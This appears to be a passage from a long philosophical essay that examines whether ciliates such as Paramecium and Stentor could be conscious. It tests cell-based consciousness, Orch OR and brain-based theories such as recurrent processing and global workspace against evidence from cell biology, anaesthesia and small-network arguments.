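Safina points out that destroying the brain ends a person's mind even if the other cells survive, but people can lose all their limbs and keep their minds. Jablonka and Ginsburg ask how an animal made of living cells can be conscious at one time and unconscious under anaesthetic at another. Reber could reply that the drug makes the cells unconscious too, and *A litmus test for plant consciousness* (2025) also treats CBC as compatible with the effects of anaesthetics.

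That reply does not work for dreamless sleep, when a person's neurons are alive and active and no drug is present. Reber would presumably have to say that the cells are still conscious but the person is not. But then the person's consciousness must depend on how the cells work together, and CBC would still need a theory to explain how. Existing theories based on the brain are attempts to provide one.

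The problem also arises within a single *Paramecium*. Cells with a nucleus descend from mergers of simpler cells, and mitochondria were once free-living bacteria. According to Robinson and colleagues, CBC's supporters hold that the first animal cell formed from three conscious cells. If so, it is unclear whether a *Paramecium* is one subject or several.

### The moral consequence

If bacteria can suffer, there could be an enormous amount of suffering. Earth has roughly 10³⁰ bacteria and similar microbes, or about 10²⁰ for each human being. Suppose someone gives CBC only one chance in a million of being true, and thinks a bacterium's suffering matters a billionth as much as a human's. Then

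$$10^{30} \times 10^{-6} \times 10^{-9} = 10^{15}$$

so the microbes would still matter as much as 10¹⁵ humans, more than 100,000 times the current population.

Supporters of the theory accept that it has moral implications. *The Sentient Cell* has a chapter on ethics, and a description of the book by the bookseller Tomlinsons says that concern for welfare needs to extend further than it does now. In 2018 Reber warned that if plants are sentient, ethical vegetarians and vegans will have to face "some uncomfortable propositions". His own theory raises harder questions, since boiling water, antibiotics and the immune system all kill bacteria.

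Robinson and colleagues see no evidence that bacteria are conscious, and so no reason to think they can suffer. But there may still be a small probability that they can, and the calculation above shows how much that could matter. One objection to this method is that it could also make electrons matter more than all living things, since there are far more electrons on Earth than bacteria, if panpsychism has even a tiny chance of being true. Someone who finds this absurd has a reason not to let huge numbers outweigh very weak evidence.

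*Precautionary Principle and Post-Mortem Brain Resuscitation*, which is about the possible suffering of revived brains, recommends taking less plausible theories of consciousness into account as long as this isn't unduly burdensome. Giving up antibiotics would fail that test, because many people and animals would die. It might not help the bacteria either, because the survivors would divide and, since food is limited, most of their descendants would soon die. If bacteria suffer, nobody knows whether a world with more of them would be better or worse.

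## The argument from Paramecium to microtubules

Bacteria such as *E. coli* have no microtubules, the protein tubes that run through the cilia of *Paramecium*. A theory that locates consciousness in microtubules would therefore exclude most of the organisms Reber counts as conscious, but might include *Paramecium*. The best-known theory of this kind is orchestrated objective reduction (Orch OR), which the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff developed in the 1990s. Both have used *Paramecium* to argue for it.

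Hameroff used the *Paramecium* example before he had a theory of consciousness. He and his colleagues had modelled microtubules as computers, in which each molecule of the protein tubulin switches between two states and influences its neighbours. Artificial intelligence researchers were estimating the brain's capacity by counting neurons and synapses, and he told them they were ignoring the processing inside each neuron. Hameroff (2014) recalls in *Consciousness, Microtubules, & 'Orch OR'* that he urged them to simulate a *Paramecium* before worrying about a brain. Then someone asked how this computing would explain love or pain, and he had no answer. The same person recommended Penrose's *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989), and in 1992 Hameroff went to Oxford to meet Penrose.

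In *Shadows of the Mind* (1994), Penrose made *Paramecium* a problem for anyone who thinks that only neurons can control sophisticated behaviour. The argument, as he and Hameroff have developed it since, runs as follows:

1. *Paramecium* swims, avoids obstacles, finds food and mates, and learns, all without synapses.
2. Its cytoskeleton, including its microtubules, controls this behaviour.
3. Neurons contain the same structures.
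4. Therefore, theories that treat a neuron as a simple switch miss a level of processing inside it.

This conclusion is about computation, and someone could accept it without believing that *Paramecium* feels anything. Hameroff (2022), in *Consciousness, Cognition and the Neuronal Cytoskeleton*, says that single-celled organisms do these things "whether conscious or not". Hameroff (1998), in *Quantum computation in brain microtubules?*, also accepted that even a vast increase in computing power would not by itself explain consciousness.

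*Consciousness in the universe* (Hameroff and Penrose, 2014) lists the behaviour of single-celled organisms among the unexplained features of consciousness, alongside the hard problem. That behaviour belongs on the list only if it involves consciousness, which the argument doesn't show.

Penrose himself was cautious on this point. *Did Consciousness Come Before Life?* (Murphy, 2025) quotes him asking whether a *Paramecium* or a human liver cell might have some rudimentary consciousness. But he thought the brain's organisation must matter a great deal, since otherwise our livers would be as conscious as our brains.

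### What controls a Paramecium

The first premise is true apart from the claim about learning, which is still in dispute. The second is weaker. Microtubules help to move the cell, because its cilia couldn't beat without them, but that doesn't show that they control when and where it moves. Hameroff, in *Funda-Mentality*, cites the neuroscientist Charles Sherrington, who wrote in 1951 that single-celled organisms have no trace of nerve but that the cytoskeleton "might serve". That was a conjecture, and biologists have since learned a lot about how *Paramecium* steers.

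In 1972 Yutaka Naitoh and Hiroshi Kaneko used detergent to strip *Paramecium* of its working membrane. When they added chemical fuel, the cilia still beat, and the dead cells swam forwards if the solution contained little calcium and backwards if it contained more. In a living cell, channels in the membrane control the calcium level.

A mutant called *pawn* gives even clearer evidence. Its voltage-sensitive calcium channels don't work, so, like the chess piece, it can't move backwards. In 1973 Ching Kung and Naitoh removed the mutant's membrane and added calcium, and its cilia reversed normally. The cytoskeleton of a *pawn* can therefore carry out the retreat, but the living cell never retreats because the signal from the membrane is missing. This suggests that the microtubules produce this movement under the membrane's control.

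Bacteria are also a problem for the second premise. *E. coli* finds its way to food with a short chain of proteins, so a cell evidently doesn't need microtubules to process information without synapses.

Hameroff could reply that these findings explain steering but not learning, and that microtubules might store whatever *Paramecium* learns. Hameroff and Penrose suggest that in neurons, the enzyme CaMKII could store memories by tagging particular tubulins in a microtubule when calcium enters the cell. The enzyme has six arms whose spacing matches the lattice of tubulins. Relatives of CaMKII may be involved in habituation in *Stentor*. However, the electrical recordings from *Stentor* suggest that habituation comes from a change in its touch receptors, and no experiment has found a memory in a ciliate's microtubules.

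The conclusion that neurons are more than simple switches is probably right anyway. The ferret experiments, for instance, suggest that one neuron can learn a time interval by itself. But the processing that the switch model leaves out could happen in the membrane or in the cell's ordinary chemistry, rather than in microtubules.

The third premise also conflicts with Hameroff and Penrose's claim that microtubules in the receiving branches of neurons are special, because they are short, stable and capped at the ends, and point in mixed directions. In other cells, they say, microtubules run outwards from near the nucleus and the cell repeatedly takes them apart. These differences might explain why brains are conscious and livers are not, but the more they matter, the less we can infer about neurons from *Paramecium*.

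### From microtubules to experience

Orch OR begins with a puzzle in physics. Quantum theory allows a particle to be in a superposition, a combination of two or more states or locations at once, yet we never see a table in two places. Penrose's explanation is that superpositions collapse by themselves. In general relativity, mass curves space and time, so an object in two places at once would produce two different curvatures. He proposed that this arrangement is unstable and lasts for a time of about

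$$\tau \approx \frac{\hbar}{E_G}$$

where ħ is Planck's constant divided by 2π and *E*<sub>G</sub> is the gravitational self-energy of the separation, which measures how far the two arrangements of mass differ. He called the collapse objective reduction because it needs no observer.

A heavier object has a larger *E*<sub>G</sub> and collapses sooner. Hameroff gives collapse times of 10⁻³⁷ seconds for an isolated one-kilogram cat and ten million years for an isolated atom.

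In the theory, each collapse is also a moment of experience. Collapses happen everywhere, but Hameroff calls the ordinary ones merely "proto-conscious" because they are random and disconnected. In the brain, microtubules are supposed to coordinate them into full conscious moments, much as musicians in an orchestra stop tuning up and start to play together. The word "orchestrated" in the theory's name refers to this coordination.

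Penrose had an independent reason for looking beyond ordinary computation. He argued from Gödel's theorem, a result about the limits of formal systems in mathematics, that human mathematical understanding can't come from a computer program. According to *Orchestrated objective reduction* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Marvin Minsky, one of several critics, objected that people can believe false things, so their mathematical understanding need not be consistent. But even if Penrose is right about mathematicians, nobody has shown that *Paramecium* does anything a computer couldn't, so the *Paramecium* argument doesn't support the part of the theory that is meant to require new physics.

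### How long one cell would need

Hameroff estimated in 1998 that a typical cell contains ten million tubulins. If each switches a billion times a second, the cell can perform 10¹⁶ operations per second, which he said could account for the adaptive behaviour of *Paramecium*. In 2014 he and Penrose estimated that each neuron contains a billion tubulins, switching ten million times a second. The total was still 10¹⁶ because the hundredfold increase in tubulins cancelled the hundredfold decrease in switching rate. This is the most that microtubules could do if they computed in this way, and we have no evidence that *Paramecium* needs anything like it.

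The relation between time and energy allows a similar estimate for consciousness. Hameroff and Penrose assume that each atomic nucleus in a tubulin separates from itself by about its own width. The energies add up, so doubling the number of tubulins halves the time. By their calculation, 20 billion tubulins would collapse after 25 milliseconds, which would allow 40 conscious moments per second. Multiplying the two figures gives a constant:

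$$N \times \tau = (2 \times 10^{10}) \times 0.025\ \text{s} = 5 \times 10^{8}\ \text{s}$$

The time in seconds is therefore 5 × 10⁸ divided by the number of tubulins in superposition. If all ten million tubulins in a cell take part, the time is 50 seconds. In 1998 Hameroff assumed that only a tenth of a neuron's tubulins would take part. At that fraction, a single cell would need 500 seconds and would have about 170 conscious moments a day.

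But ten million is probably much too low for *Paramecium*, which has 4,000 cilia. A microtubule contains about 1,600 tubulins per micrometre. A cilium contains the equivalent of about 18 microtubules and is about 10 micrometres long, so it has nearly 300,000 tubulins. Together, the cilia have about 1.2 billion, not counting the rest of the cell's cytoskeleton.

| System | Tubulins in superposition | Time to collapse |
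|---|---|---|
| 20,000 neurons | 20 billion | 25 milliseconds |
| 1,000 neurons | 1 billion | 0.5 seconds |
| *Paramecium*, all the tubulin in its cilia | 1.2 billion | 0.4 seconds |
| *Paramecium*, a tenth of it | 120 million | 4 seconds |
| Typical cell, all its tubulin | 10 million | 50 seconds |
| Typical cell, a tenth of it | 1 million | 8 minutes |

The third row is the most favourable to a conscious *Paramecium*, but it requires every cilium to stay in one shared quantum state while beating four to eight times. It also assumes that all the ciliary tubulin takes part, whereas Hameroff assumed only 0.1% for brains when he adopted the figure of a billion tubulins per neuron. With 0.1% of *Paramecium*'s ciliary tubulin, collapse would take about seven minutes, but the cell backs away from an obstacle in a fraction of a second.

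In his 1998 paper, Hameroff seems to accept that small organisms are not conscious. One of the paper's predictions links the onset of rudimentary consciousness to animals of the early Cambrian, about 540 million years ago, whose cytoskeletons had become large and complex enough to support it. Single-celled organisms with cilia are much older. On this version of the theory, *Paramecium* would be an example of what microtubules can do without consciousness.

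### Decoherence

Collisions with water molecules and other disturbances normally destroy a superposition, in a process called decoherence. In 2000 the physicist Max Tegmark calculated that a superposition in a microtubule would last about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Hameroff and two colleagues revised the calculation in 2002 and got between 10 and 100 microseconds. Even their upper figure is only 1/250 of the 25 milliseconds that a conscious moment was supposed to take.

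Heat is a related difficulty. By Penrose's formula, a 25-millisecond event involves about 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴ electronvolts, roughly a trillionth of the typical thermal energy of a molecule at body temperature. (Hameroff's 1998 paper gives 10⁻¹⁰ electronvolts, which doesn't fit the formula.) Hameroff replied that the energy appears almost instantaneously, so its power is enormous. But a sudden release doesn't increase the total energy available to change a protein.

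His better reply is that cells might shield their microtubules by turning the surrounding fluid into a gel during the quantum phase, then back into liquid so that the microtubules can communicate with the rest of the cell. This cycle could happen 40 times a second in a brain, but in a single cell the gel would have to last for seconds or minutes, and the isolated microtubules couldn't help the cell steer during that time.

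Critics also doubted that tubulin could switch between shapes in the coordinated way the original theory required, given what biologists know about how microtubules assemble. Hameroff and Penrose no longer rely on changes of shape and now think the quantum states may lie in the electrons of ring-shaped groups inside the protein, perhaps in the electrons' magnetic orientation. Mapping Ignorance's *On the quantum theory of consciousness* calls the newer version even less believable. It cites the chemist Jeffrey Reimers and colleagues, who want a precise description of these states, of how they become entangled, and of how they could last long enough.

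There is some evidence on the other side. In *Orch OR*, Hameroff cites quantum effects in photosynthesis, which happen in warm, wet cells, and coherent vibrations in microtubules at ordinary temperatures. Supporters also cite measurements by Anirban Bandyopadhyay's group in Japan as signs of coherence lasting up to 100 microseconds in a single microtubule.

If that interpretation is correct, a collapse within 100 microseconds would need five trillion tubulins. A human brain has more than enough, if millions of neurons can share one quantum state. *Paramecium* has only 1.2 billion and would need about 4,000 times as many. So shortening the conscious moments might allow the theory to work for brains, but it would rule out a conscious *Paramecium*.

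### Anaesthetics and tubulin

Hameroff's interest in microtubules led him to anaesthetics. As a young doctor he received an early paper by Allison and Nunn reporting that anaesthetics make microtubules fall apart. The later work on *Tetrahymena* weakened this idea, and Orch OR no longer depends on it. According to the theory, anaesthetic molecules settle in greasy pockets inside tubulin and disturb the electrons there, while the microtubule keeps its shape.

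Anaesthetics bind to tubulin, but they also bind to hundreds of other proteins. Hameroff argues that decades of research found no correlation between a drug's potency and its effects on membrane receptors, and that genetic and protein studies point to microtubules instead. He also says that anaesthetics block consciousness and have few other effects on the body. This last claim is hard to reconcile with their effects on memory, the spinal cord and the cilia of the airways, let alone on *Paramecium*.

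Hameroff and the engineer Rich Watt tested anaesthetics in a chamber containing an electrical discharge, and found that the more potent drugs suppressed the discharge more strongly. They took this as a clue that anaesthetics hinder the movement of electrons in brain proteins. But like the experiments on firefly luciferase, their result shows that a correlation with potency can appear where there is no consciousness, so such a correlation proves little.

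Drugs that stabilise microtubules provide a better test, because they might make an animal harder to anaesthetise if anaesthetics work by disturbing microtubules. In 2013 Emerson and colleagues tested this in tadpoles, using a fluorescent anaesthetic related to anthracene. The anaesthetic bound to tubulin in the animals' brains, and tadpoles that had spent an hour in a stabilising drug needed significantly more of it to stop moving. Hameroff and Penrose call this "the most definitive anesthetic experiment yet performed".

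It is good evidence that microtubules help explain how this anaesthetic immobilises tadpoles. Emerson and colleagues extended their conclusion only to some steroid anaesthetics, after finding that a drug that stabilises microtubules also weakened the effect of allopregnanolone. Yet the closely related steroid pregnanolone anaesthetises only chordates, and tubulin alone can't explain this because other animals have it too.

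In a 2024 study in *eNeuro*, Khan and colleagues injected a small group of rats with epothilone B, a drug that reaches the brain and stabilises microtubules. They then had the rats breathe 4% isoflurane, an anaesthetic used on people, and timed how long each rat took to lose its righting reflex, the tendency to roll back onto its feet. After epothilone B, the rats took 69 seconds longer on average than after an injection without the drug. The difference was nearly twice the typical variation between measurements, and tolerance from repeated exposure to isoflurane did not explain it.

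This is the most direct evidence so far that microtubules matter for an inhaled anaesthetic in a mammal. But the drug only delayed the loss of the reflex. Isoflurane was also building up in the rats' bodies during the test, so a rat that breathed less or absorbed the gas more slowly would have kept the reflex longer too. Measuring the steady concentration needed to keep the reflex suppressed would avoid this problem.

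Even if isoflurane acts on microtubules, its effect may not involve quantum physics. Neurons use microtubules as tracks for carrying supplies to their synapses, so stabilising them could change how synapses respond to the drug. Michael Wiest, who led the rat study, argued in 2025 that its result supports a quantum theory of consciousness, but the result fits this ordinary explanation equally well. To favour the quantum theory, an experiment would have to detect a quantum state in living microtubules and show that it disappears when consciousness does.

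### Drugs that break microtubules down

If consciousness depends on microtubules, a drug that destroys them should make people unconscious. Colchicine, a gout drug, stops microtubules from assembling, but patients who take it remain conscious. The philosophers Rick Grush and Patricia Churchland raised this objection in 1995.

Penrose and Hameroff answered that the critics had seriously misunderstood the evidence about colchicine. The best reply is that very little of the drug reaches the brain and microtubules in mature neurons are unusually stable. When researchers put colchicine directly into rats' brains, the animals learned less well. These points largely defeat the argument from gout patients. But poor learning is very different from unconsciousness, and damaged transport inside neurons would explain it. The objection would be strong again if an animal stayed awake after a drug broke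 down most of the microtubules in its cortex.

### Needed for behaviour, or the seat of experience

Even if microtubules do control everything *Paramecium* does, it wouldn't follow that experience happens in them. Many parts of an organism are necessary for its behaviour without being conscious. *Paramecium* also needs its calcium channels and its supply of chemical energy, and a person needs a tongue to speak.

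Hameroff replies that theories based on computation between neurons have failed to explain experience, so we should look inside neurons. Churchland, in *Does consciousness emerge from quantum processes?*, praises the proposal's boldness but points out that neuroscientists also can't yet fully explain how people remember a joke or control their eye movements, and few would conclude that these require new physics. Awareness may be harder to explain, but moving it into microtubules doesn't make it easier. In Orch OR, Hameroff simply states that a collapse comes with experience, just as Reber states that a living cell does.

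Hameroff also no longer places the origin of consciousness in the Cambrian. In *Consciousness Came Before Life*, Hameroff, Bandyopadhyay and Lauretta (2024) suggest that collapses among ring-shaped molecules on the early Earth produced a primitive kind of pleasure, which drove the origin of life. Murphy objects that this confuses consciousness with what it may have needed in order to arise. If collapses in simple molecules can produce pleasure, *Paramecium* might have experiences however few tubulins it has, but it would not need microtubules to have them.

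## Theories that require neural structure, feedback or broadcasting

Most scientific theories of consciousness are based on brains, not on cells or microtubules. Todd Feinberg and Jon Mallatt think that consciousness requires a nervous system with a particular structure. The neuroscientist Victor Lamme thinks it requires recurrence, in which later stages of perception send signals back to earlier ones. According to global workspace theory, which the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene helped develop, consciousness requires a system that broadcasts selected information across the brain. A ciliate has no nervous system, so it doesn't meet Feinberg and Mallatt's requirement. But it has feedback loops and signals that reach the whole cell, so whether it satisfies Lamme's theory or global workspace theory depends on their exact wording.

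### Feinberg and Mallatt's criteria

Feinberg and Mallatt (2020), in *Phenomenal Consciousness and Emergence*, divide organisms into three levels. Single cells are at the level of life. Most worms are a level higher, with reflexes and a simple "core brain" that controls things like rhythmic movement and arousal. Feinberg and Mallatt think only animals at the highest level are conscious. Those animals have:

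- many neurons of many types (they suggest more than 100,000, with a question mark)
- elaborate sense organs, such as eyes that form images
- sensory pathways with several levels, and extensive signalling back and forth within and between the senses
- neurons arranged as maps, so that neighbouring neurons respond to neighbouring points in the surroundings or on the body
- ways of coding things as good or bad
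- selective attention, arousal and memory

Feinberg and Mallatt consider these features together sufficient for consciousness in a living animal. Most researchers derive such lists from the human or mammalian cortex, but Feinberg and Mallatt began with two assumptions. They assumed that an animal whose brain combines mapped signals from several senses experiences a unified image of its surroundings, and that an animal capable of complex learning from reward and punishment has good and bad feelings. A rat learning to walk to a lever and press it for food would be an example of such learning.

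Feinberg and Mallatt found that only vertebrates, arthropods and cephalopods (such as octopuses and squid) meet both conditions. They then completed the list with other neural features that all three groups share. The three groups evolved their complex brains separately, so Feinberg and Mallatt think consciousness arose three times, between 560 and 520 million years ago.

A ciliate fails almost every item. *Paramecium* can tell a touch on the front from a touch on the rear, but only because they change its voltage in opposite directions. That voltage is nearly the same everywhere in the cell, so it can't serve as a map. No one has shown that a ciliate can learn a complex new behaviour for a reward.

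Feinberg and Mallatt exclude roundworms too, because they think these worms only react. A worm that loses a scent trail searches for it again, but without a target. Mallatt and colleagues contrast this with an experiment on hunting spiders. Each spider could see prey on one of two perches from the top of a cylinder. To reach the prey, it had to climb down to where the prey was out of sight, then choose between two winding paths made of bent poles. The spiders had never seen the apparatus before, and clear plastic around the prey kept in its smell. They still took the right path more often than the wrong one, usually two to four times as often.

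This is good evidence that the spiders remembered where the prey was and planned a route. It is weaker evidence about whether worms and ciliates are conscious, because a reaction can be conscious. Someone who snatches a hand from a hot stove is only reacting, but still feels pain. An organism that can't plan may still feel what is touching it, even if it can't picture a distant goal.

### Do the criteria assume what they should prove?

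Reber and colleagues complain that they have never seen a coherent defence of the idea that consciousness needs a nervous system, and that for most researchers it is "simply a proclamation". This is a fair description of some definitions. *Comparative animal consciousness* (Irwin, Chittka and colleagues, 2022), an editorial that Mallatt co-wrote, defines consciousness as experience "arising from the material substrate of a nervous system". Adopting that definition rules out conscious ciliates without any evidence about ciliates.

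Feinberg and Mallatt assume that animals with certain maps or abilities are conscious. It doesn't follow that organisms without them are not conscious, just as "all dogs are mammals" doesn't imply that cats are not mammals. *A Traditional Scientific Perspective on the Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* (2021), which restates their theory, still concludes that consciousness requires maps from several senses.

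The same paper calls the premises tentative hypotheses that future discoveries could refute. That answers the charge of dogmatism, but it is hard to see what discovery would refute the requirement for maps. If researchers found an organism that behaved impressively without maps, a supporter could classify it as not conscious.

A better defence is that the two assumptions pick out the same three groups of animals, which Mallatt and colleagues regard as support for both. This does show that sensory maps and flexible learning tend to occur together. However, these are also the most mobile animals, and an animal that travels far to hunt or escape would benefit from both whether or not it felt anything.

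Where researchers draw the boundary of consciousness also depends on where they start. *Fish do not feel pain and its implications for understanding phenomenal consciousness* starts from the mammalian cortex and requires layers, columns and strong long-range connections, or something that works the same way. Birds seem to meet this requirement, but fish don't. In *The evolutionary and genetic origins of consciousness in the Cambrian Period*, Feinberg and Mallatt (2013) start from sensory maps and include all vertebrates, even those without a developed cortex. Reber starts from bacteria and includes all living things.

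*Renewed Perspectives on the Deep Roots and Broad Distribution of Animal Consciousness* (2020) argues against any sudden threshold for consciousness because nervous systems evolved gradually. This is a good reason to doubt that consciousness begins at 100,000 neurons. But consciousness could have increased gradually from the first simple nervous systems, in which case ciliates would still not be conscious.

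### Recurrent processing theory

Lamme based his theory on how the brain responds to images. For about the first 100 milliseconds, signals travel forwards through a series of visual areas, which Lamme calls the feedforward sweep. Early areas detect simple features such as the slant of a line, and later ones detect things like faces. The later areas then begin to send signals back to the earlier ones, and the two influence each other repeatedly.

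*Visual Functions Generating Conscious Seeing* (Lamme, 2020) describes what this feedback seems to do. Monkeys looked at a square made of short lines, on a background of lines that slanted differently. Neurons in the first visual area of the cortex initially responded the same way to lines in the square and lines in the background, but a moment later they responded more strongly to those in the square. Each neuron covers only a small part of the scene, so it needs information from elsewhere to respond differently when its line belongs to a larger figure.

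When the monkeys were under anaesthetic, the initial response remained but the later difference disappeared. The same thing happened when awake monkeys failed to see the square. Lamme concluded that the feedforward sweep is unconscious and that vision becomes conscious through feedback. He thinks feedback within the visual areas is enough for experience, and that it has to spread to the front of the brain only for the animal to report what it saw or hold it in working memory.

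*A Deeper Look at the “Neural Correlate of Consciousness”* states the most general form of the theory, which is that recurrence is necessary and sufficient for consciousness in any system.

The evidence that recurrence is necessary for consciousness, at least in human vision, is better than the evidence that it is sufficient. One experiment that Lamme cites used an illusion in which three notched discs make people see a triangle that isn't there. Masking the image removed the brain signals associated with the illusion. Distracting people with an earlier target did not, even though they often failed to report what they were shown. Lamme takes this to mean that the distracted people saw the triangle but couldn't access the experience. Someone who thinks they didn't see it will conclude that recurrence can occur without consciousness. *Concepts of visual consciousness and their measurement*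 (2008) points out that the only sign of the unreported experience is the recurrence, so it isn't clear how to test the claim.

### Feedback loops in a cell

If the feedback requirement is worded as generally as possible, a ciliate would count as conscious. During an action potential in *Paramecium*, calcium entering the cell raises the voltage, which lets in more calcium. *Stentor* may have a slower feedback loop. If enzymes activated by calcium alter its touch receptors during habituation, a late step in the response to one tap changes the first step in the response to the next.

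But liver cells and bacteria also have chemical feedback loops. If any such loop is enough for consciousness, nearly every living cell is conscious, and Lamme's theory leads to a view close to Reber's.

The feedback that Lamme studied makes the response to one line depend on the rest of the scene, whereas the calcium loop in *Paramecium* only amplifies a signal. Jennings's observation that a *Paramecium* touching a solid object may ignore heat is a closer parallel, because the response to one stimulus depends on another. But this may not involve feedback, since contact and heat could both act on the membrane voltage and their effects could add up.

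Researchers who apply the theory to animals use narrower conditions. *Conscious birds* (2025) requires connections in both directions along the sensory pathways, and evidence that signals travel both ways during perception. A ciliate has no chain of sensory areas for signals to travel along. But these are conditions for nervous systems, so they leave open whether another kind of feedback could be enough.

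Mallatt and colleagues also think that consciousness requires feedback, and they report that nobody has found electrical feedback signals in plants. They mention a loop in legumes, in which roots and shoots exchange signals to control the growth of root nodules, but set it aside because most of its steps are chemical. The calcium loop in *Paramecium*, however, is electrical, so requiring electrical feedback would not exclude ciliates. How the feedback is organised seems more important than whether it is electrical.

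### Global workspace theory

According to global workspace theory, many specialised processes run in the brain at once, and most of them are unconscious. Information becomes conscious when it enters a shared system, the workspace, which makes it available to all the other processes. The person can then report it, remember it and use it to decide what to do. On this theory, information is conscious if and only if it is broadcast in this way.

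The workspace has a limited capacity, so information has to compete for it. In *Unpacking the complexities of consciousness* (Mudrik, Boly and colleagues, 2025), Dehaene explains that the workspace handles one conscious task at a time, so if two come in quick succession, the second has to wait. He thinks the workspace consists of neurons with long connections, spread over the front and sides of the brain. When information enters the workspace, activity in these neurons rises suddenly and sustains itself for at least 100 to 200 milliseconds, which he calls ignition.

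In one experiment, researchers showed monkeys a dot so faint that they only sometimes noticed it. Visual areas responded strongly whether or not a monkey reported the dot, but neurons in the prefrontal cortex ignited only when the monkey reported it. These neurons also ignited when a monkey reported a dot that wasn't there. This supports a link between ignition and what the monkeys believed they saw. Lamme would reply that the prefrontal activity reflects the report, and that the experience had already occurred in the visual areas.

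### Is a calcium signal a broadcast?

The calcium signal in *Stentor* has some features of a broadcast. Only a strong enough tap triggers the signal, which then affects the whole cell. The same calcium makes the contractile fibres shorten and probably also activates the enzymes that store the memory of the tap. In *Paramecium*, a single calcium spike reverses the beat of thousands of cilia.

But a workspace has to carry many different messages. Researchers recorded from prefrontal neurons in monkeys watching sequences of pictures. They could tell from the neurons' activity which picture had appeared, where it came in the sequence, and whether the sequence had broken the usual pattern. A calcium spike varies mainly in size and duration, so although it can make the cilia reverse, it carries little information about what the cell has met.

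There is also no known competition between signals in *Paramecium*. If something touched the cell's front and rear at once, the two effects on its voltage would presumably tend to cancel out. In a workspace, one piece of information would enter and the other could enter only later.

Dehaene also lists kinds of information that remain unconscious even in a human brain. One kind is stored only in the strengths of synapses and can affect behaviour without being active in the workspace. If *Stentor* stores the memory of earlier taps in altered touch receptors, that memory is similar. Another kind is a brief wave of activity that fades before ignition. A calcium spike that causes one contraction and then disappears looks more like such a wave than like information the brain holds and uses for several purposes.

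Global workspace theory probably requires competition, varied content and flexible use as well as a broadcast, and nobody has shown that a ciliate has the first three. If a calcium signal that reaches every part of a structure were enough, blood vessels would have workspaces too, because calcium waves also spread through the muscle in their walls and make it contract.

Researchers have barely begun to apply global workspace theory even to insects, which are much more complex than single-celled organisms. *The exploration of consciousness in insects* (2025) suggests that researchers might in future ask whether insects would be conscious according to the theory.

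### The small network argument

Herzog and colleagues applied the small network argument to recurrence and to loops of perception and action, but it can also be used to test more demanding conditions. If the smallest system that meets a theory's conditions doesn't seem conscious, the theory's defender must either accept that it is conscious anyway or add another condition.

One of their examples is a network of seven neurons. Three compete with one another and exchange signals with three input neurons, and the seventh controls how sensitive the network is. According to the models they discuss, this is enough for a simple kind of learning and working memory. Because the network has competition and feedback to the inputs, it is also a rough version of a tiny workspace.

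| Proposed condition | Small system that meets it | Closest equivalent in a ciliate |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrence | Two neurons connected to each other | Voltage and calcium reinforcing each other |
| Synchrony | Three connected neurons firing together | Cilia reversing after a single spike |
| Competition with feedback | Seven neurons | None known |
| A loop of perception and action | A thermostat | The avoiding reaction |

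Adding attention doesn't help much, because a model can represent it as one extra input from a few more neurons. Adding cognition doesn't help much either, since a pocket calculator is better than most people at finding the square root of 2.

Requiring complexity seems more promising. Herzog and colleagues considered an early proposal that a conscious system must have a tightly connected core with a large range of internal states. They met this requirement with nine neurons in three clusters. The neurons in a cluster settle on a shared state by voting on one binary digit at a time. The first vote takes 100 milliseconds, the second 50, the third 25, and so on. For *p* digits, the total time in milliseconds is

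$$100 + 50 + 25 + \dots = 200\left(1 - \frac{1}{2^{p}}\right)$$

This is always less than 200, however large *p* is. With ten digits, each cluster has 1,024 possible states, and with twenty, more than a million. Real neurons could not do this for long, because the eighth vote would have to be faster than a spike, which takes about a millisecond. The example therefore shows that the formal requirement is too easy to meet, but not that nine real neurons could have a million states.

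Complex behaviour over time doesn't require a network. Herzog and colleagues note that a model of a single neuron, with three equations, can settle into a steady state, oscillate or behave chaotically. *Paramecium*, a ciliate, also produces action potentials from interacting changes in voltage and calcium, so it can probably produce complex dynamics of this kind too.

A ciliate is a real organism that meets several of the proposed conditions while feeding and avoiding obstacles, so nobody can dismiss it as an artificial case, as they might a two-neuron network. But many people are less sure that a ciliate lacks experience than that the network does. Reber would readily accept that ciliates are conscious, so he would have to object to these theories on other grounds.

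The small network argument doesn't apply to Feinberg and Mallatt's full list, because no small network has 100,000 neurons, image-forming eyes and maps from several senses. But they then have to explain why experience needs all of these features.

### What the replies cost

One reply is to accept that very small networks might be conscious, and Herzog and colleagues cite Lamme as allowing that they might have a vanishingly small amount of consciousness. This is consistent, but it makes minds hard to count. Suppose two networks of three neurons are each conscious, and someone connects them. There might then be one mind, two minds, or several new ones made of different combinations of neurons. *Paramecium* has thousands of cilia and many chemical loops, so anyone who thinks feedback is enough for consciousness needs a rule for deciding whether it has one mind or thousands.

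Lamme returned to this problem in *Challenges for theories of consciousness* (2018), asking whether researchers should accept that consciousness is so widespread or look for "missing ingredients" that would set a lower limit.

Another option is to restrict the theory to brains. *General and specific consciousness* describes a biological view on which conscious states are identical to neural states. In one version, the experience of seeing motion is activity in a particular visual area, if that area is part of the right kind of biological system. A ciliate would then not have experiences like ours, though it might have experiences of some other kind.

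This reply is hard for Lamme and Dehaene to use. Mudrik and colleagues list both of their theories as functionalist, which means that consciousness depends on what a system does, not what it is made of. Dehaene accepts that a machine could in principle have the right architecture, so he can't exclude *Stentor* just because it has no neurons. He could say that he is only explaining which processes in human and animal brains are conscious, but then his theory would leave open whether a ciliate is conscious.

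Scale might matter instead. A workspace with seven neurons has room for very few messages, and few processes could use them. A system plausibly needs many parts to have anything like our experience. But anyone who proposes a minimum size has to explain how many parts are needed, what they must do, and why, or the minimum is just a way to exclude awkward cases. They must also explain why neurons count as parts and ion channels don't, since a ciliate has an enormous number of molecules.

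Lamme's work on vision suggests that the feedback has to organise a percept, for example by grouping lines into a figure and separating it from the background. He calls this perceptual organisation and thinks it is central to the difference between unconscious and conscious seeing. The calcium loop in *Paramecium* doesn't organise a percept, and neither do two neurons that merely excite each other.

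I think this is the best of the replies, because it draws on the experiments that originally supported the theory. However, it means that recurrence alone is no longer sufficient for consciousness. It is also open to a new version of the small network argument, since a fairly small network could presumably group a few lines into a figure. It is unclear, too, what would count as perceptual organisation in an organism that has only touch and chemical senses. Pain is a conscious experience, but it doesn't obviously involve separating a figure from a background.

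In *Brains and Where Else?*, the biologist Michael Levin and his colleague Nicolas Rouleau examine what popular theories of consciousness require and conclude that little of it is specific to brains. They think researchers focus on brains mainly out of convention and a lack of imagination. SelfAwarePatterns' *Fundamental and naturalistic panpsychism* (2025) agrees that consciousness might exist outside brains, but considers it unproductive to conclude that the liver could be conscious.

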